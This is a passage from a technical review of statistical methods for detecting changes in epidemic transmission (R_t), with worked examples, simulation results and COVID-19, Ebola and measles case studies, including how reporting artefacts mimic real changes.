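Johnson and Pedersen (2025), in *Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models*, developed a version of this for an SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered groups. Their method first converts the data into a noisy daily estimate of the transmission rate. For example, if 1,000 people are infectious, nearly everyone else is susceptible and 250 people catch the infection in a day, the estimate is 0.25. A filter then uses these estimates to calculate the probability that the true rate has already jumped. Their prior allowed any rate between 0 and 0.5 and assumed a change every 100 days on average.

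The filter was tested on 200 simulated epidemics in which the transmission rate fell from 0.25 to 0.206. With an assumed infectious period of seven days, R fell from 1.75 to 1.44. The drop equaled the standard deviation of the noise in a single day's reading.

| Alarm threshold | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17 days | 13–23 days | 1% |
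| 90% | 19 days | 17–28 days | 0.5% |
| 99% | 28 days | 24–46 days | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 99% added 11 days to the median delay and prevented one false alarm in 200 epidemics. But analysts would need to know the number of infectious people every day to achieve these delays. The model also uses the same noise level for the daily reading whether there are 50 infectious people or 50,000, so the filter is probably overconfident when there are few cases.

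Johnson and Pedersen also report that the most probable date at the time of the alarm was exactly right in all 600 of their simulations, which included 400 with larger drops. This accuracy is surprising because, when the noise is as large as the drop, the first reading after the change will be closer to the old rate about 31% of the time, so the estimated date should often be at least a day late.

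When applied to confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United Kingdom, the filter dated a rise in transmission to 14 December 2021. The more contagious Omicron variant had been spreading rapidly since 6 December and accounted for about half of cases by the 13th. This agreement is reassuring, although the rise was so steep that most methods would probably have detected it.

Later data can also make an apparent change disappear. Suppose a third window in our example has 156 cases from a total infectiousness of 120, so its ratio is back at 1.30. If we compare everything after the supposed change with everything before it, z falls from 2.1 to 1.2. The low second window might have been chance, or R might have dropped briefly and recovered, but there is no longer good evidence for a lasting change.

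### An unknown number of changes

An outbreak may change course several times, so some methods estimate the number of changes along with their dates.

*A Bayesian nonparametric method for detecting rapid changes in disease transmission* (Creswell, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) introduced EpiCluster, which does this within the renewal model. EpiCluster assumes that R_t is constant between jumps. Its Pitman–Yor process prior gives a probability to each way of dividing the record into periods, without fixing the number of periods, and a further prior favours fewer changes. Creswell and colleagues used it both in real time and in hindsight. In COVID-19 data from Australia and Hong Kong, it detected changes that coincided with the introduction of restrictions.

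*Detecting changes in the transmission rate of a stochastic epidemic model*, by Huang, Morsomme and colleagues, uses an SIR model with a yes-or-no marker for whether the transmission rate changes at each observation date. The prior on these markers makes a change unlikely at any given date and can make two changes in a row even less likely. Extra changes also carry an automatic penalty, because each new period needs its own transmission rate and the prior for that rate spreads its probability over many values that don't fit. The Bayes factor for our two windows was below 1 for the same reason.

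In a simulated epidemic with changes at weeks 3 and 10, the method gave high probability only to the true changes, although it was less certain about exactly when the second occurred. Huang and colleagues also tried two general-purpose algorithms that look for changes in the average count, and both found false changes at weeks 1 and 2. An epidemic with constant transmission can grow rapidly, so its average count changes every week. Analysts therefore need to test whether cases have changed relative to total infectiousness or to what an epidemic model predicts.

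### Cumulative sums

Cumulative-sum monitoring is an older and simpler approach. Bastian and Kutta (2025), in *TWIN*, trace it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on continuous inspection. The idea is to add up small pieces of evidence that would not be convincing separately. To watch for a fall in R from 1.3 to 1.0, an analyst can:

1. give each week a score, which is the log score under R = 1.0 minus the log score under R = 1.3;
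2. add the score to a running total;
3. reset the total to zero if it becomes negative;
4. raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, here 5.

If total infectiousness is 100 every week and the counts are Poisson, the score is 30 minus 0.262 times the number of cases. Five weeks might look like this:

| Week | Cases | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | −3.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
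| 3 | 135 | −5.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 104 | +2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 97 | +4.6 | 7.3 |

The alarm comes in week 5. The total was last at zero in week 3, so the best estimate is that R fell between weeks 3 and 4. Without the reset, a long stable period would build up a large negative total, which the evidence for a change would first have to cancel.

With a threshold of 5, false alarms come on average no more often than once every 148 weeks (e^5). This limit assumes Poisson variance. If the variance is three times as large, false alarms could come as often as about once every five weeks on average. The analyst can restore the 148-week limit by dividing every score by three, but an alarm would then typically come four weeks, rather than two, after a fall to 1.0.

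The analyst also has to choose the new value of R in advance. If R fell only to 1.2, the average score would still be negative and the total would rarely build up. To reduce this problem, the analyst can run several cumulative sums, each for a different new value of R.

This version also assumes that the analyst knows the old value of R. Bastian and Kutta describe a later approach that estimates the normal level from a training period, which must contain no change. It then compares each new stretch of data with that period, using a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm during all the monitoring that follows. Common versions take longer to detect a change that comes late in the monitoring. Bastian and Kutta's own method, TWIN, reduces this problem by comparing the most recent data with an equally long stretch from the start of the record, for many different lengths. In a new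 outbreak, however, it may be hard to find a training period in which R was constant.

### Testing again every week

An analyst who runs 20 independent weekly tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm if R never changes. Reporting only the significant week would make an ordinary fluctuation look like a real change in R.

The chance of a false alarm is different when the tests share data. If each test compares all the cases so far with a fixed value of R, and every week adds the same amount of information, the chance over 20 weeks is about 25%. It still grows towards 100% with further tests. False alarms from overlapping data also tend to come in runs, so three significant results in a row may be hardly more convincing than one.

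The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of planned tests. With 20 tests, each would need a z-score of about 3 to signal a change. This is stricter than necessary when the tests use overlapping data, so it delays the detection of real changes. A threshold designed for the whole monitoring period, as in cumulative-sum monitoring, makes better use of the data.

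If R is constant and the model's other assumptions are correct, the chance that the Bayes factor for a change ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks. This limit holds only if the analyst chooses the prior for R and the weights for all possible change dates, including future ones, before monitoring begins. It doesn't apply if the analyst tests a new date each week and keeps the best result.

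Another option is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Online FDR Controlling Procedures for Statistical SIS Model*, do this for daily case counts. Their model assumes an epidemic is always in one of three states: declining, stable or growing. Each day they use the last 30 days of data to calculate the probability that the epidemic is not growing. They raise an alarm only if this probability is low enough and its average over all alarms so far, including the new one, is at most 5%. An alarm with a 10% chance of being wrong is therefore acceptable if earlier alarms were much more certain.

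One study used 500 simulations of 530 days each to compare its method with existing ones, including LORD++, which uses a p-value for each day. The table shows the share of alarms that were false and the share of growing days each method detected. The ratio is the expected number of new cases on a growing day divided by the recent daily average.

| Simulated data | Hwang and Park: false | Hwang and Park: found | LORD++: false | LORD++: found |
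|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.2 | 0% | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Ratio 1.2, weekday pattern | 3.8% | 98.5% | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| Ratio 1.05 | 4.5% | 93.1% | 0.4% | 65.0% |
| Ratio 1.05, weekday pattern | 9.0% | 89.7% | 3.4% | 64.0% |

Counts were only about 10% higher on Mondays and 10% lower on Saturdays, but this weekday pattern made nearly a third of LORD++'s alarms false when growth was fast. Hwang and Park's method also exceeded its 5% limit when growth was slow. All the simulated counts were Poisson apart from the weekday pattern, so overdispersion could cause further false alarms.

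This method tests for growth rather than for a change in R, so if R stays at 1.2 for two months, an alarm on every day is correct. Limiting the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, also suits routine surveillance, where there will be many real increases, better than a single outbreak. If nothing ever changes, every alarm is false, so a 5% limit on this rate is the same as a 5% limit on the chance of any alarm.

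### Missed changes and delays in simulations

Analysts often skip a formal test and watch for the estimated R_t to cross 1. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference*, measured how well this works for EpiEstim, EpiNow2 and two neural networks, the existing UDENet and their own CIRL. They simulated 100 epidemics for each of three situations: a single change in R_t, a drop followed by a later rise, and the same drop and rise with many counts replaced by zeros to imitate missing reports. The table shows the share of epidemics in which each method missed the change, followed by the median delay in time steps.

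| Method | One change | Two changes | Two changes, missing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | 0%, 6 | 0%, 6 | 0%, 6 |
| EpiNow2 | 0%, 8 | 1%, 47 | 3%, 52 |
| UDENet | 97%, −39 | 97%, −29 | 100%, none |
| CIRL | 1%, 1 | 1%, 1 | 2%, 5 |

EpiEstim's delay is about what we would expect from a seven-day window. EpiNow2's delays were much longer when there were two changes, probably because its smooth curve stayed on the same side of 1 at the first change and crossed it only later.

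CIRL looks much faster than the other methods, but the comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A negative delay means the estimate crossed 1 before R_t had changed. When Yu and colleagues replaced CIRL's model of missing reports with a plain Poisson model, the median delay was −10 steps, yet the share of missed changes was 0%. A method whose estimate crossed 1 at random could also score well on these two measures.

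CIRL may also have had an advantage that it wouldn't have during an outbreak. When Yu and colleagues analysed real epidemics, they trained the network on the whole observed period and then estimated R_t within it. If they did the same in the simulations, the estimates around a change were based partly on counts from after it. R_t crossing 1 is also a narrow definition of a change, since a fall from 2.5 to 1.2 would not count.

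### Three change points in Germany

*Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg et al., 2020) is one of the best-known change-point analyses of COVID-19. It fits an SIR model to daily reported cases in Germany up to 21 April 2020 and allows up to three changes in the transmission rate, each spread over a few days. The model also includes a delay between infection and reporting and a weekly reporting pattern.

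Germany had tightened its restrictions in three steps: it cancelled large events around 9 March, closed schools and many shops on 16 March, and banned most social contact on 23 March. The estimated changes matched these dates closely:

| Intervention | 95% range of the prior for the date | Estimated date (95% interval) | Daily growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large events cancelled | 3–15 March | 7 March (3–10) | 12% |
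| Schools and shops closed | 14–18 March | 16 March (14–18) | 2% |
| Contact ban | 21–25 March | 24 March (21–26) | −3% |

Growth was about 30% a day before the first change. Dehning and colleagues concluded that all three steps were needed to stop exponential growth.

However, they had centred the priors for the change dates on the intervention dates. For the second change, the estimated interval is the same as the prior's, so the case counts added almost no information about the date. Wider priors gave consistent results, which suggests that the slowdown itself was real. But the close match in the table is much weaker evidence than it would be if the model had estimated the dates without such priors, as in the measles study.

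The number of changes was also uncertain. Models with no change or one change fitted clearly worse, but the scores for two and three changes differed by less than one standard error. In the two-change model, the second change was more gradual and covered part of the effect that the three-change model assigned to the contact ban.

The preprint *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) shows how the results developed as data arrived. It fits one change in transmission to data up to 25 March, two to data up to 1 April and three to data up to 9 April. Each dataset ends two to three weeks after the latest change. Most of that time was the delay between infection and reporting, which the model estimated at 11.4 days.

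Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, reached a different conclusion. They used the dates when symptoms began, estimated the missing ones, and worked backwards to the likely dates of infection. They then estimated the change points without using the intervention dates. In their analysis, infections stopped growing around 10 March, before the schools closed and almost two weeks before the contact ban. Infections then fell by about 2% a day until 27 March and by about 6% a day after that.

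They attribute the disagreement mainly to the data. Dehning and colleagues assumed a constant reporting delay, but the delay between symptoms and reporting changed during March, which altered the shape of the reported case curve. Küchenhoff and colleagues' dates are also somewhat more uncertain because they had to estimate 28% of the symptom dates and the reconstruction smooths the infection curve.

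A fall in infections doesn't necessarily mean that R_t is below 1. If total infectiousness is 100 and R_t drops overnight from 3 to 1.2, new infections fall from 300 to 120 a day, even though the epidemic will eventually start growing again. Dehning and colleagues made a similar argument in their reply, which attributed the early fall to a gradual decrease in contacts. One sudden drop could hardly explain 17 days of decline, but a continuing decrease might. The two studies therefore agree that transmission fell substantially in early March, but disagree about whether R_t was below 1 before the contact ban.

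### Did the intervention cause the change?

Even a precise date for a change would not show what caused it. The German interventions came a week apart, so any date from 6 to 26 March is within three or four days of one of them. Dates picked at random from those three weeks would also appear to confirm that the interventions worked.

Other things were changing at the same time. Küchenhoff and colleagues point out that Chancellor Angela Merkel appealed for social distancing on 11 March, that people were seeing reports from overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, and that many had started working from home. These changes could have reduced transmission without any legal restriction. They could also have made the restrictions more effective, in which case there is no clear way to separate their effects. Küchenhoff and colleagues therefore describe their change points as associated with the interventions.

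The estimated date also depends on the assumed delay. Case counts mainly show when the curve of reports bent, which is the date of the change plus the time from infection to report. Dehning and colleagues' prior for this delay had a median of 8 days, but the fitted estimate was 11.4. With a delay of 8 days, the same bends would put the changes about three days later. An analyst who holds the dates close to the interventions can therefore get a good fit by adjusting the delay, even if the dates are wrong.

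Fixing the change points exactly at the intervention dates is even riskier. When Huang and colleagues did this in their simulated epidemic, using dates that didn't match the true changes, their estimates of the transmission rates were biased. Such a model also can't detect a change that happened before the intervention, which would be the clearest sign that something else was responsible.

Evidence from several places is more useful than evidence from one. If regions introduce the same measure at different times and transmission falls each time, a national news story or a change in the weather is a less plausible explanation. Differences between groups can help too. In Germany, infections among people aged 80 and over peaked around 25 March, about two weeks after the national turning point. Küchenhoff and colleagues suggest that the virus reached this group later and that many of the infections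 happened in care homes, which school closures and travel restrictions affected only indirectly.

It is also hard to conclude that an intervention had no effect. Huang and colleagues analysed Ebola cases from 2014 in Guéckédou, a prefecture in Guinea with 292,000 inhabitants. They found probable changes in March, when schools closed and laboratories confirmed that the disease was Ebola, and in August, when the government closed borders. R fell from 2.25 to 1.08 after the first change and to 0.74 after the second. They found no change in October, when the government banned public celebrations of Eid, and suggest that this measure may have had less effect. But the model located changes only to the nearest month, and a single prefecture may have had too few cases by then for the model to detect a moderate effect.

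## How many cases and how much time does it take to detect a real change?

Even a well-designed test can miss a change in transmission if there are only a few cases, because small counts vary a lot by chance. A test needs more cases when the change is smaller or the counts are noisier, and detection takes as long as the outbreak takes to produce those cases.

### How precise can an estimate of R be?

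Suppose a window has C cases and a summed total infectiousness of Λ. Under the Poisson assumption, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of those cases for a given R) is

C × ln R − R × Λ + a constant.

It peaks at R = C/Λ, the usual estimate. If the peak is flat, many other values of R fit almost as well, so the estimate is imprecise. If it is sharp, only a narrow range fits. The curvature, which measures this sharpness, is C/R². On average C is R × Λ, so the average curvature is

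Fisher information = Λ/R.

The inverse of the Fisher information, R/Λ, is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of R can have. Parag and Donnelly use this result to explain why some changes are hard to detect. If R is 1, the smallest possible standard error is 0.1 when total infectiousness (Λ) is 100, and reducing it to 0.01 requires a total infectiousness of 10,000. A better algorithm can't improve on this unless it uses other information, such as wastewater data or an informative prior.

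### A sample-size calculation

Suppose an analyst wants to detect a drop in R from 1.3 to 1.0 by comparing two windows with equal total infectiousness. The test uses the 5% level and should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The true difference then has to be 2.80 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, plus 0.84 so that 80% of results pass it. This gives

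0.3 = 2.80 × √(1.3/Λ + 1.0/Λ), so Λ ≈ 200.

Detecting this drop requires a total infectiousness of about 200 in each window, or about 260 cases before the drop and 200 after it. If the variance is three times the Poisson variance, the required total infectiousness rises to 600 per window. With the totals of 100 and 120 in the earlier example, the chance of detecting this drop was only 54%.

| Change in R | Total infectiousness per window, Poisson | With three times the variance |
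|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 0.8 | 37 | 110 |
| 1.3 to 1.0 | 200 | 600 |
| 1.1 to 0.9 | 390 | 1,180 |
| 1.3 to 1.2 | 1,960 | 5,900 |

If total infectiousness is 100 a day, the second window takes two days to reach 200. At 10 a day it takes 20 days, or 60 with the larger variance. At 1 a day it takes more than six months, and R could easily change again in that time.

A long stable record before the drop helps, but even if the analyst knew the old R exactly, the window after the drop would still need about 100 cases. Searching for the date of the drop or testing every week can require a threshold of about 3, and each window then needs about 380 cases.

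### Why are rises harder to detect than falls?

Governments usually impose restrictions when there are many cases, while a resurgence often starts after a period with few cases. Suppose R falls from 1.2 to 0.8 when total infectiousness is 500 a day. The test needs total infectiousness to add up to about 100 in each window, so one day of cases is enough. If R later rises from 0.8 back to 1.2 when total infectiousness is 10 a day, the same test takes ten days.

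Parag and Donnelly measured this asymmetry by simulating 1,000 epidemics for each of five infectious diseases. R rose or fell through 1 along an S-shaped curve, steep in some simulations and gradual in others. They used EpiFilter to calculate the daily probability that R was above 1 (for a rise) or at or below 1 (for a fall), from both filtered and smoothed estimates. They measured the delay from when the smoothed probability first passed 50% to when the filtered probability did. They repeated this with a threshold of 95% and divided each delay by the disease's mean generation time.

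With perfect reporting and a known generation interval, detecting a resurgence took at least 5 to 10 times longer than detecting control, and the delay was about one generation. The prior also favoured values of R above 1, which should have made a resurgence easier to detect.

These delays measure how far a real-time analyst lags behind one with hindsight, not the time since R changed. The ratio of 5 to 10 depends mainly on the difference in case numbers. A higher R reduces the Fisher information, but going from 0.8 to 1.2 increases the variance by only half, while the quiet period in the example increases it fifty-fold. Parag and Donnelly note that analysts can detect a rise without much delay if it affects most cases during a large epidemic.

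Yu and colleagues' neural network detected changes with a median delay of one step, but this doesn't contradict these limits because they didn't count false alarms. They also used the same parameters in every simulation of a given situation, so their results don't show how the delay depends on the number of cases.

Flaws in real surveillance data add to the asymmetry. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, extend the Fisher information to incomplete data. If laboratories confirm only half of infections, the information about R halves. Late reports remove more information during growth, because more of the total infectiousness is recent. In simulations of COVID-19, an algorithm that weighed the costs of lockdowns against those of infections started lockdowns two to four weeks later when reports were incomplete and late,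 but lifted them less than a week later. For Ebola, it started them four to five weeks later and lifted them one to two weeks later. These delays partly reflect the assumed costs as well as the time needed to detect a change.

### How a national R_t can hide a local rise

The national R_t is an average of the local values, weighted by each area's total infectiousness. Suppose district A has a total infectiousness of 900 and an R of 0.8, while district B has 100 and an R of 1.5. If neither R changes, the next four generations look like this:

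| Generation | Cases in A | Cases in B | National R_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 150 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 576 | 225 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 461 | 338 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 369 | 506 | 1.10 |

In the first generation, the 95% interval for the national R_t is 0.81 to 0.93, so an analyst would confidently report a decline. By the time the national figure is clearly above 1, district B has five times as many cases as it started with. The national R_t has also risen by a quarter, for the same reason as in the earlier example with age groups.

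If R in district B had only just risen from 0.8 to 1.5, the national figure would have moved from 0.80 to 0.87. Detecting that national rise takes a total infectiousness of about 2,700, or nearly three generations of national data. In district B's own data, detecting the rise would take a total infectiousness of only 37, or about a third of a generation. The national data include more cases, but not enough to make up for how much the other districts dilute the change.

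Watching the highest local R instead would cause false alarms. If 20 districts each have a total infectiousness of 10 and a true R of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.6 on average. Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026), in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability*, recommend a compromise called E, which weights each area's R by R itself:

E = (0.8² + 1.5²)/(0.8 + 1.5) = 1.26 for the two districts.

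Applying the formula directly to the estimates for the 20 stable districts gives an E of about 1.1, so E is much less sensitive to noise than the maximum but still somewhat too high. E also ignores the size of each area, so a district with ten cases can count as much as one with thousands.

*Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection* applies E to six COVID-19 datasets, including ones from Israel, Norway and New Zealand. All six contain resurgences that began locally before spreading, so they are a better test of whether E detects real rises than of how often it gives false alarms.

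### Superspreading

Some people infect many others, while most infect nobody. Epidemiologists often describe the number of people each case infects with a negative binomial distribution, with mean R and dispersion parameter k. A smaller k means fewer people cause most of the infections. The variance of the next generation's cases is 1 + R/k times the Poisson variance.

For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put k at about 0.1, which implies that around 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of transmission. *Superspreading quantified from bursty epidemic trajectories* got 0.11 with a different method, based on municipal case counts. Meagher and Friel (2022), in *Assessing epidemic curves for evidence of superspreading*, estimated that the most infectious 20% of people in Ireland accounted for about 75% to 98% of expected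 infections. Allowing for these differences between people made their estimates of R_t less certain.

Suppose 40 people are infected, R is 1 and k is 0.1. About 79% of them will infect nobody, but the group still has a 16% chance of causing at least 60 new cases, compared with about 0.2% under a Poisson model. With exactly 60 cases, the estimate of R is 1.5 and the Poisson 95% interval is 1.12 to 1.88. This interval excludes 1, so one large cluster can look like a rise in transmission.

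The next generation of cases should help to show whether R has changed. If R is still 1, the 60 new cases will lead to about 60 more, and the estimate will fall back to 1. If R is 1.5, they will lead to about 90. One more generation isn't conclusive, though, because even with an R of 1, 60 people would cause 90 or more cases about 13% of the time. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA* also concludes that large differences in infectiousness make early growth rates vary widely by chance.

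Superspreading also increases the sample size needed. With k = 0.1 and a complete record of infections, detecting the drop from 1.3 to 1.0 would require a total infectiousness of about 2,500 in each window, instead of 200.

A larger epidemic solves this problem if the extra variation comes from differences between people, because these average out as infections increase and the estimate becomes more precise. But *Inference under Superspreading* (2020) notes that many models either ignore overdispersion or assume that the dispersion of the total count stays constant as infections increase. With a constant dispersion of 10, daily counts vary by at least 32% however many cases there are, so detecting the drop from 1.3 to 1.0 would always take at least about 24 days of data on each side of the change. Constant dispersion might suit a disease whose transmission varies from day to day, for example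 with the weather.

In simulations by Němcová and colleagues where the variance was six times the mean, nominal 90% intervals from a Poisson model, which ignores overdispersion, contained the true R only 50% of the time. For Ebola in Guinea in 2014–2015, the Poisson intervals rarely included 1, which suggested that the epidemic was nearly always clearly growing or clearly shrinking. Intervals that allowed for overdispersion often included 1.

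They also warn that their dispersion estimates mix superspreading with irregular reporting. *Monitoring real-time transmission heterogeneity from incidence data* goes further and estimates a time-varying k alongside R_t, which could help to distinguish a burst of cases from a shift in transmission. But case counts alone may not show whether the burst came from infections or from how clinics recorded them.

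### Do early-warning signals avoid these limits?

Some researchers look for signs that R is approaching 1 instead of estimating R. When R is below 1 but infections keep arriving from elsewhere, as in the measles study, outbreaks become larger and last longer as R approaches 1. The variance of the counts should therefore rise, and so should their autocorrelation (the correlation between one day's count and the next).

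This could in theory give a warning before an epidemic starts growing, but the variance is hard to estimate. With 15 independent daily counts, the standard error of the estimate is nearly 40% of the variance, and autocorrelation makes the estimate even less precise.

*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested ten indicators in 27 European countries. In theory, nearly all of them should have risen before the second wave, but 22 of the 270 tests showed a significant rise and 61 showed a significant fall.

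Their explanation is that the first wave was still declining when R began to rise again, so the variance was still falling with the number of cases. In their simulations, most indicators worked well if R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days. If it stayed there for only 25 days and then rose quickly, the usual significance test almost never detected the coming wave. Analysts couldn't use a fall in the indicators as a warning instead, because the indicators also fell when there was no second wave.

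O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, got better results by combining variance, autocorrelation and skewness (how lopsided the distribution of counts is) and restarting the calculation after each wave. Across the countries they studied, the combined signal came 13.2 days before the second wave on average, but 5 days after the start of the third. In the United Kingdom, it missed the first wave, came 48 days before the second and came 10 days after the start of the third. They agree with Dablander and colleagues that infections need time to settle between waves.

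The 13.2-day lead may overstate how early the signals detected a rise in transmission. O'Brien and Clements measured it from the date when cases began to increase significantly, which can be well after R passes 1. They reported how often the signals missed a wave, but not how often they were false alarms.

Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, tested whether the signals work when the theory's assumptions hold. They scored each indicator by the probability that it would be higher near a new wave than at another time, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Where R had risen slowly and the noise was roughly normal, rising variance scored 0.67 to 0.71. Elsewhere it scored 0.09 to 0.20, because the variance tended to fall. The longest lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which ran more than 70,000 tests a week for about 600,000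 people. Proverbio and colleagues used the whole record to work out how fast R had risen, so an analyst at the time wouldn't have known whether to trust the signal.

The only controlled experiment so far used water fleas and a parasite that spreads better in warm water. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) analysed four populations kept too cold for an epidemic and four that gradually warmed until one could start. Variance rose significantly in one of the cold populations and two of the warmed ones. The experimenters tested only 12 animals per population every three days and usually found very few infections. A cold population could therefore give a false alarm just because the count started switching between zero and one.

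Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025) are more optimistic about early-warning signals in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, which studies detailed local data from the United Kingdom. But they don't expect a warning before a sudden change in transmission, because R doesn't approach 1 gradually. The signals might help with slow changes in places with excellent data, but they are least useful when an outbreak is new or changes quickly.

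### What does it mean if a test finds nothing?

A test can detect no change because R hasn't changed or because there is too little data. If total infectiousness is 30 in each window, a test at the 5% level detects a drop in R from 1.3 to 1.0 only 19% of the time. It finds no change 81% of the time when R has dropped and 95% of the time when R has stayed the same, so a negative result is only 1.2 times as likely without a drop as with one. With 200 in each window, the ratio is nearly five, which makes a negative result useful evidence against a drop of that size.

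The confidence interval for the difference in R is more informative than the test result alone. If there are 33 cases in the first window and 30 in the second, each from a total infectiousness of 30, the estimated change is −0.10. The 95% interval runs from −0.62 to +0.42, so R could have fallen or risen substantially. With 2,200 and 2,180 cases, each from a total infectiousness of 2,000, the interval is −0.08 to +0.06, and the analyst can reasonably conclude that any change was smaller than 0.1. These intervals assume Poisson variance, and overdispersion would widen both.

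Before claiming that transmission is stable, an analyst should choose the smallest change that would matter and check whether the interval rules it out. A Bayes factor close to 1, such as the 0.87 in the earlier example, is also inconclusive.

Officials may still have good reason to act on inconclusive evidence. In Parag and colleagues' work on the timing of interventions, the right threshold for acting depends on the relative harms of acting too early and too late. If correct decisions do no harm and missing a resurgence is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting once the probability of a resurgence reaches 10%.

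## Which reporting artefacts look like a change in transmission?

More cases narrow the interval around R_t, but they don't correct the bias that arises when health services change how they find or count cases. A new testing rule, a closed laboratory or a public holiday can move the estimate as much as a lockdown does. These artefacts leave different patterns in the counts, so analysts can often recognise them, especially if they know when each person fell ill as well as when the case was reported.

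### When does under-reporting bias R_t?

Surveillance usually misses many infections. Write ρ_t for the reporting fraction, the share of day t's infections that end up in the data. Reported cases are then ρ_t × I_t, and the simple estimate of R_t becomes

apparent R_t = ρ_t × I_t / (w_1 × ρ_(t−1) × I_(t−1) + w_2 × ρ_(t−2) × I_(t−2) + …)

If the fraction never changes, the same ρ multiplies the top and every term on the bottom, so it cancels. Clinics that find 10% of infections give the same R_t, on average, as clinics that find all of them. If the fraction does change, it no longer cancels:

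apparent R_t = true R_t × ρ_t / (average of recent reporting fractions)

The average weights each past day by its share of total infectiousness. Suppose true R is 1, every generation has 1,000 infections, and the reporting fraction rises from 30% to 45% within one generation interval:

| Generation | Infections | Reporting fraction | Reported cases | Apparent R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | – |
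| 2 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 45% | 450 | 1.0 |

The Poisson interval for apparent R in the third generation is 1.36 to 1.64, so an analyst would confidently report growth. In daily data, the peak is slightly lower and wider. If the generation interval is two to four days, as before, and the reporting fraction rises by five percentage points a day for three days, apparent R peaks at 1.44 on the third day and is back to 1 on the seventh.

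The error disappears only because the fraction detected stops rising. If that fraction instead grows by a twentieth of its current value each generation, it takes about eight generations to go from 30% to 45%. The estimated R_t is 5% too high the whole time, so an outbreak with a true R_t of 0.97 would appear to be growing.

Gostic and colleagues warn that even when the fraction of infections reported stays constant, the usual uncertainty intervals for R_t are too narrow, because the methods assume that surveillance caught every infection. They suggest flagging R_t estimates as potentially biased for a few weeks after any known change in data collection.

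### Changes in testing

Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, simulated epidemics in a population of one million, in which testing initially found 10% of cases. An abrupt change in the testing criteria on day 40 made estimates of R_t temporarily wrong by up to a factor of two, but the bias was slight when the fraction of cases found changed gradually over 40 days.

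Real changes in reporting can be larger. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimated that the share of cases detected and reported in mainland China was 3.5% before 19 January 2020 and 36.6% afterwards. If the share had risen overnight, apparent R would have been about ten times too high for one generation of infections. Both percentages are model estimates with wide intervals, but even the closest ends of those intervals imply a threefold rise.

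A common check is test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive. Pitzer and colleagues' simulations show why it needs care. In their starting scenario, there are five tests and one positive result for every ten true cases, so positivity is 20%. It could double to 40% in two ways:

- Clinics find twice as many of the true cases with the same number of tests. Apparent R temporarily doubles.
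- Clinics run half as many tests but still find the same share of true cases. R_t is unbiased.

When reported cases halve, the number of tests distinguishes a cut in testing from a fall in transmission, because it also halves only if clinics have cut back. Pitzer and colleagues also found that they could recover the correct R_t from the total number of people tested when only the detection of true cases had changed. This works because testing in their simulations grows in proportion to the epidemic. It would fail where laboratories always run at a fixed capacity, such as 500 tests a day.

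Positivity also rises when infections become more common, and it falls when doctors start testing people with milder symptoms. *Characterization of test positivity among patients with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* describes how US states first limited tests to travellers and close contacts, and some later restricted them again when demand exceeded supply. Test counts have their own reporting artefacts. In California, the number of negative results jumped more than eightfold on 13 March 2020, with no matching jump in confirmed cases.

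### New case definitions and cleared backlogs

On 12 February 2020, China began counting patients in Hubei province as cases if they had been diagnosed from their symptoms, without a positive laboratory test. The change added more than 15,000 cases in one day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* says the stated purpose was to clear a backlog of tests, and notes that earlier modelling studies usually stopped just before the jump.

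China issued seven editions of its diagnostic criteria in the first months of the pandemic, but *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* found that only the fifth coincided with an abrupt change in the counts.

A broader definition can raise the reporting fraction permanently, which has the effect shown above. It can also bring in weeks of old patients at once, as any cleared backlog does. Suppose R is 1, 100 people fall ill each day, and the generation interval is again two to four days. A laboratory works at half speed for three days and catches up on the fourth:

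| Day | Reported cases | Apparent R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 250 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 100 | 1.0 |

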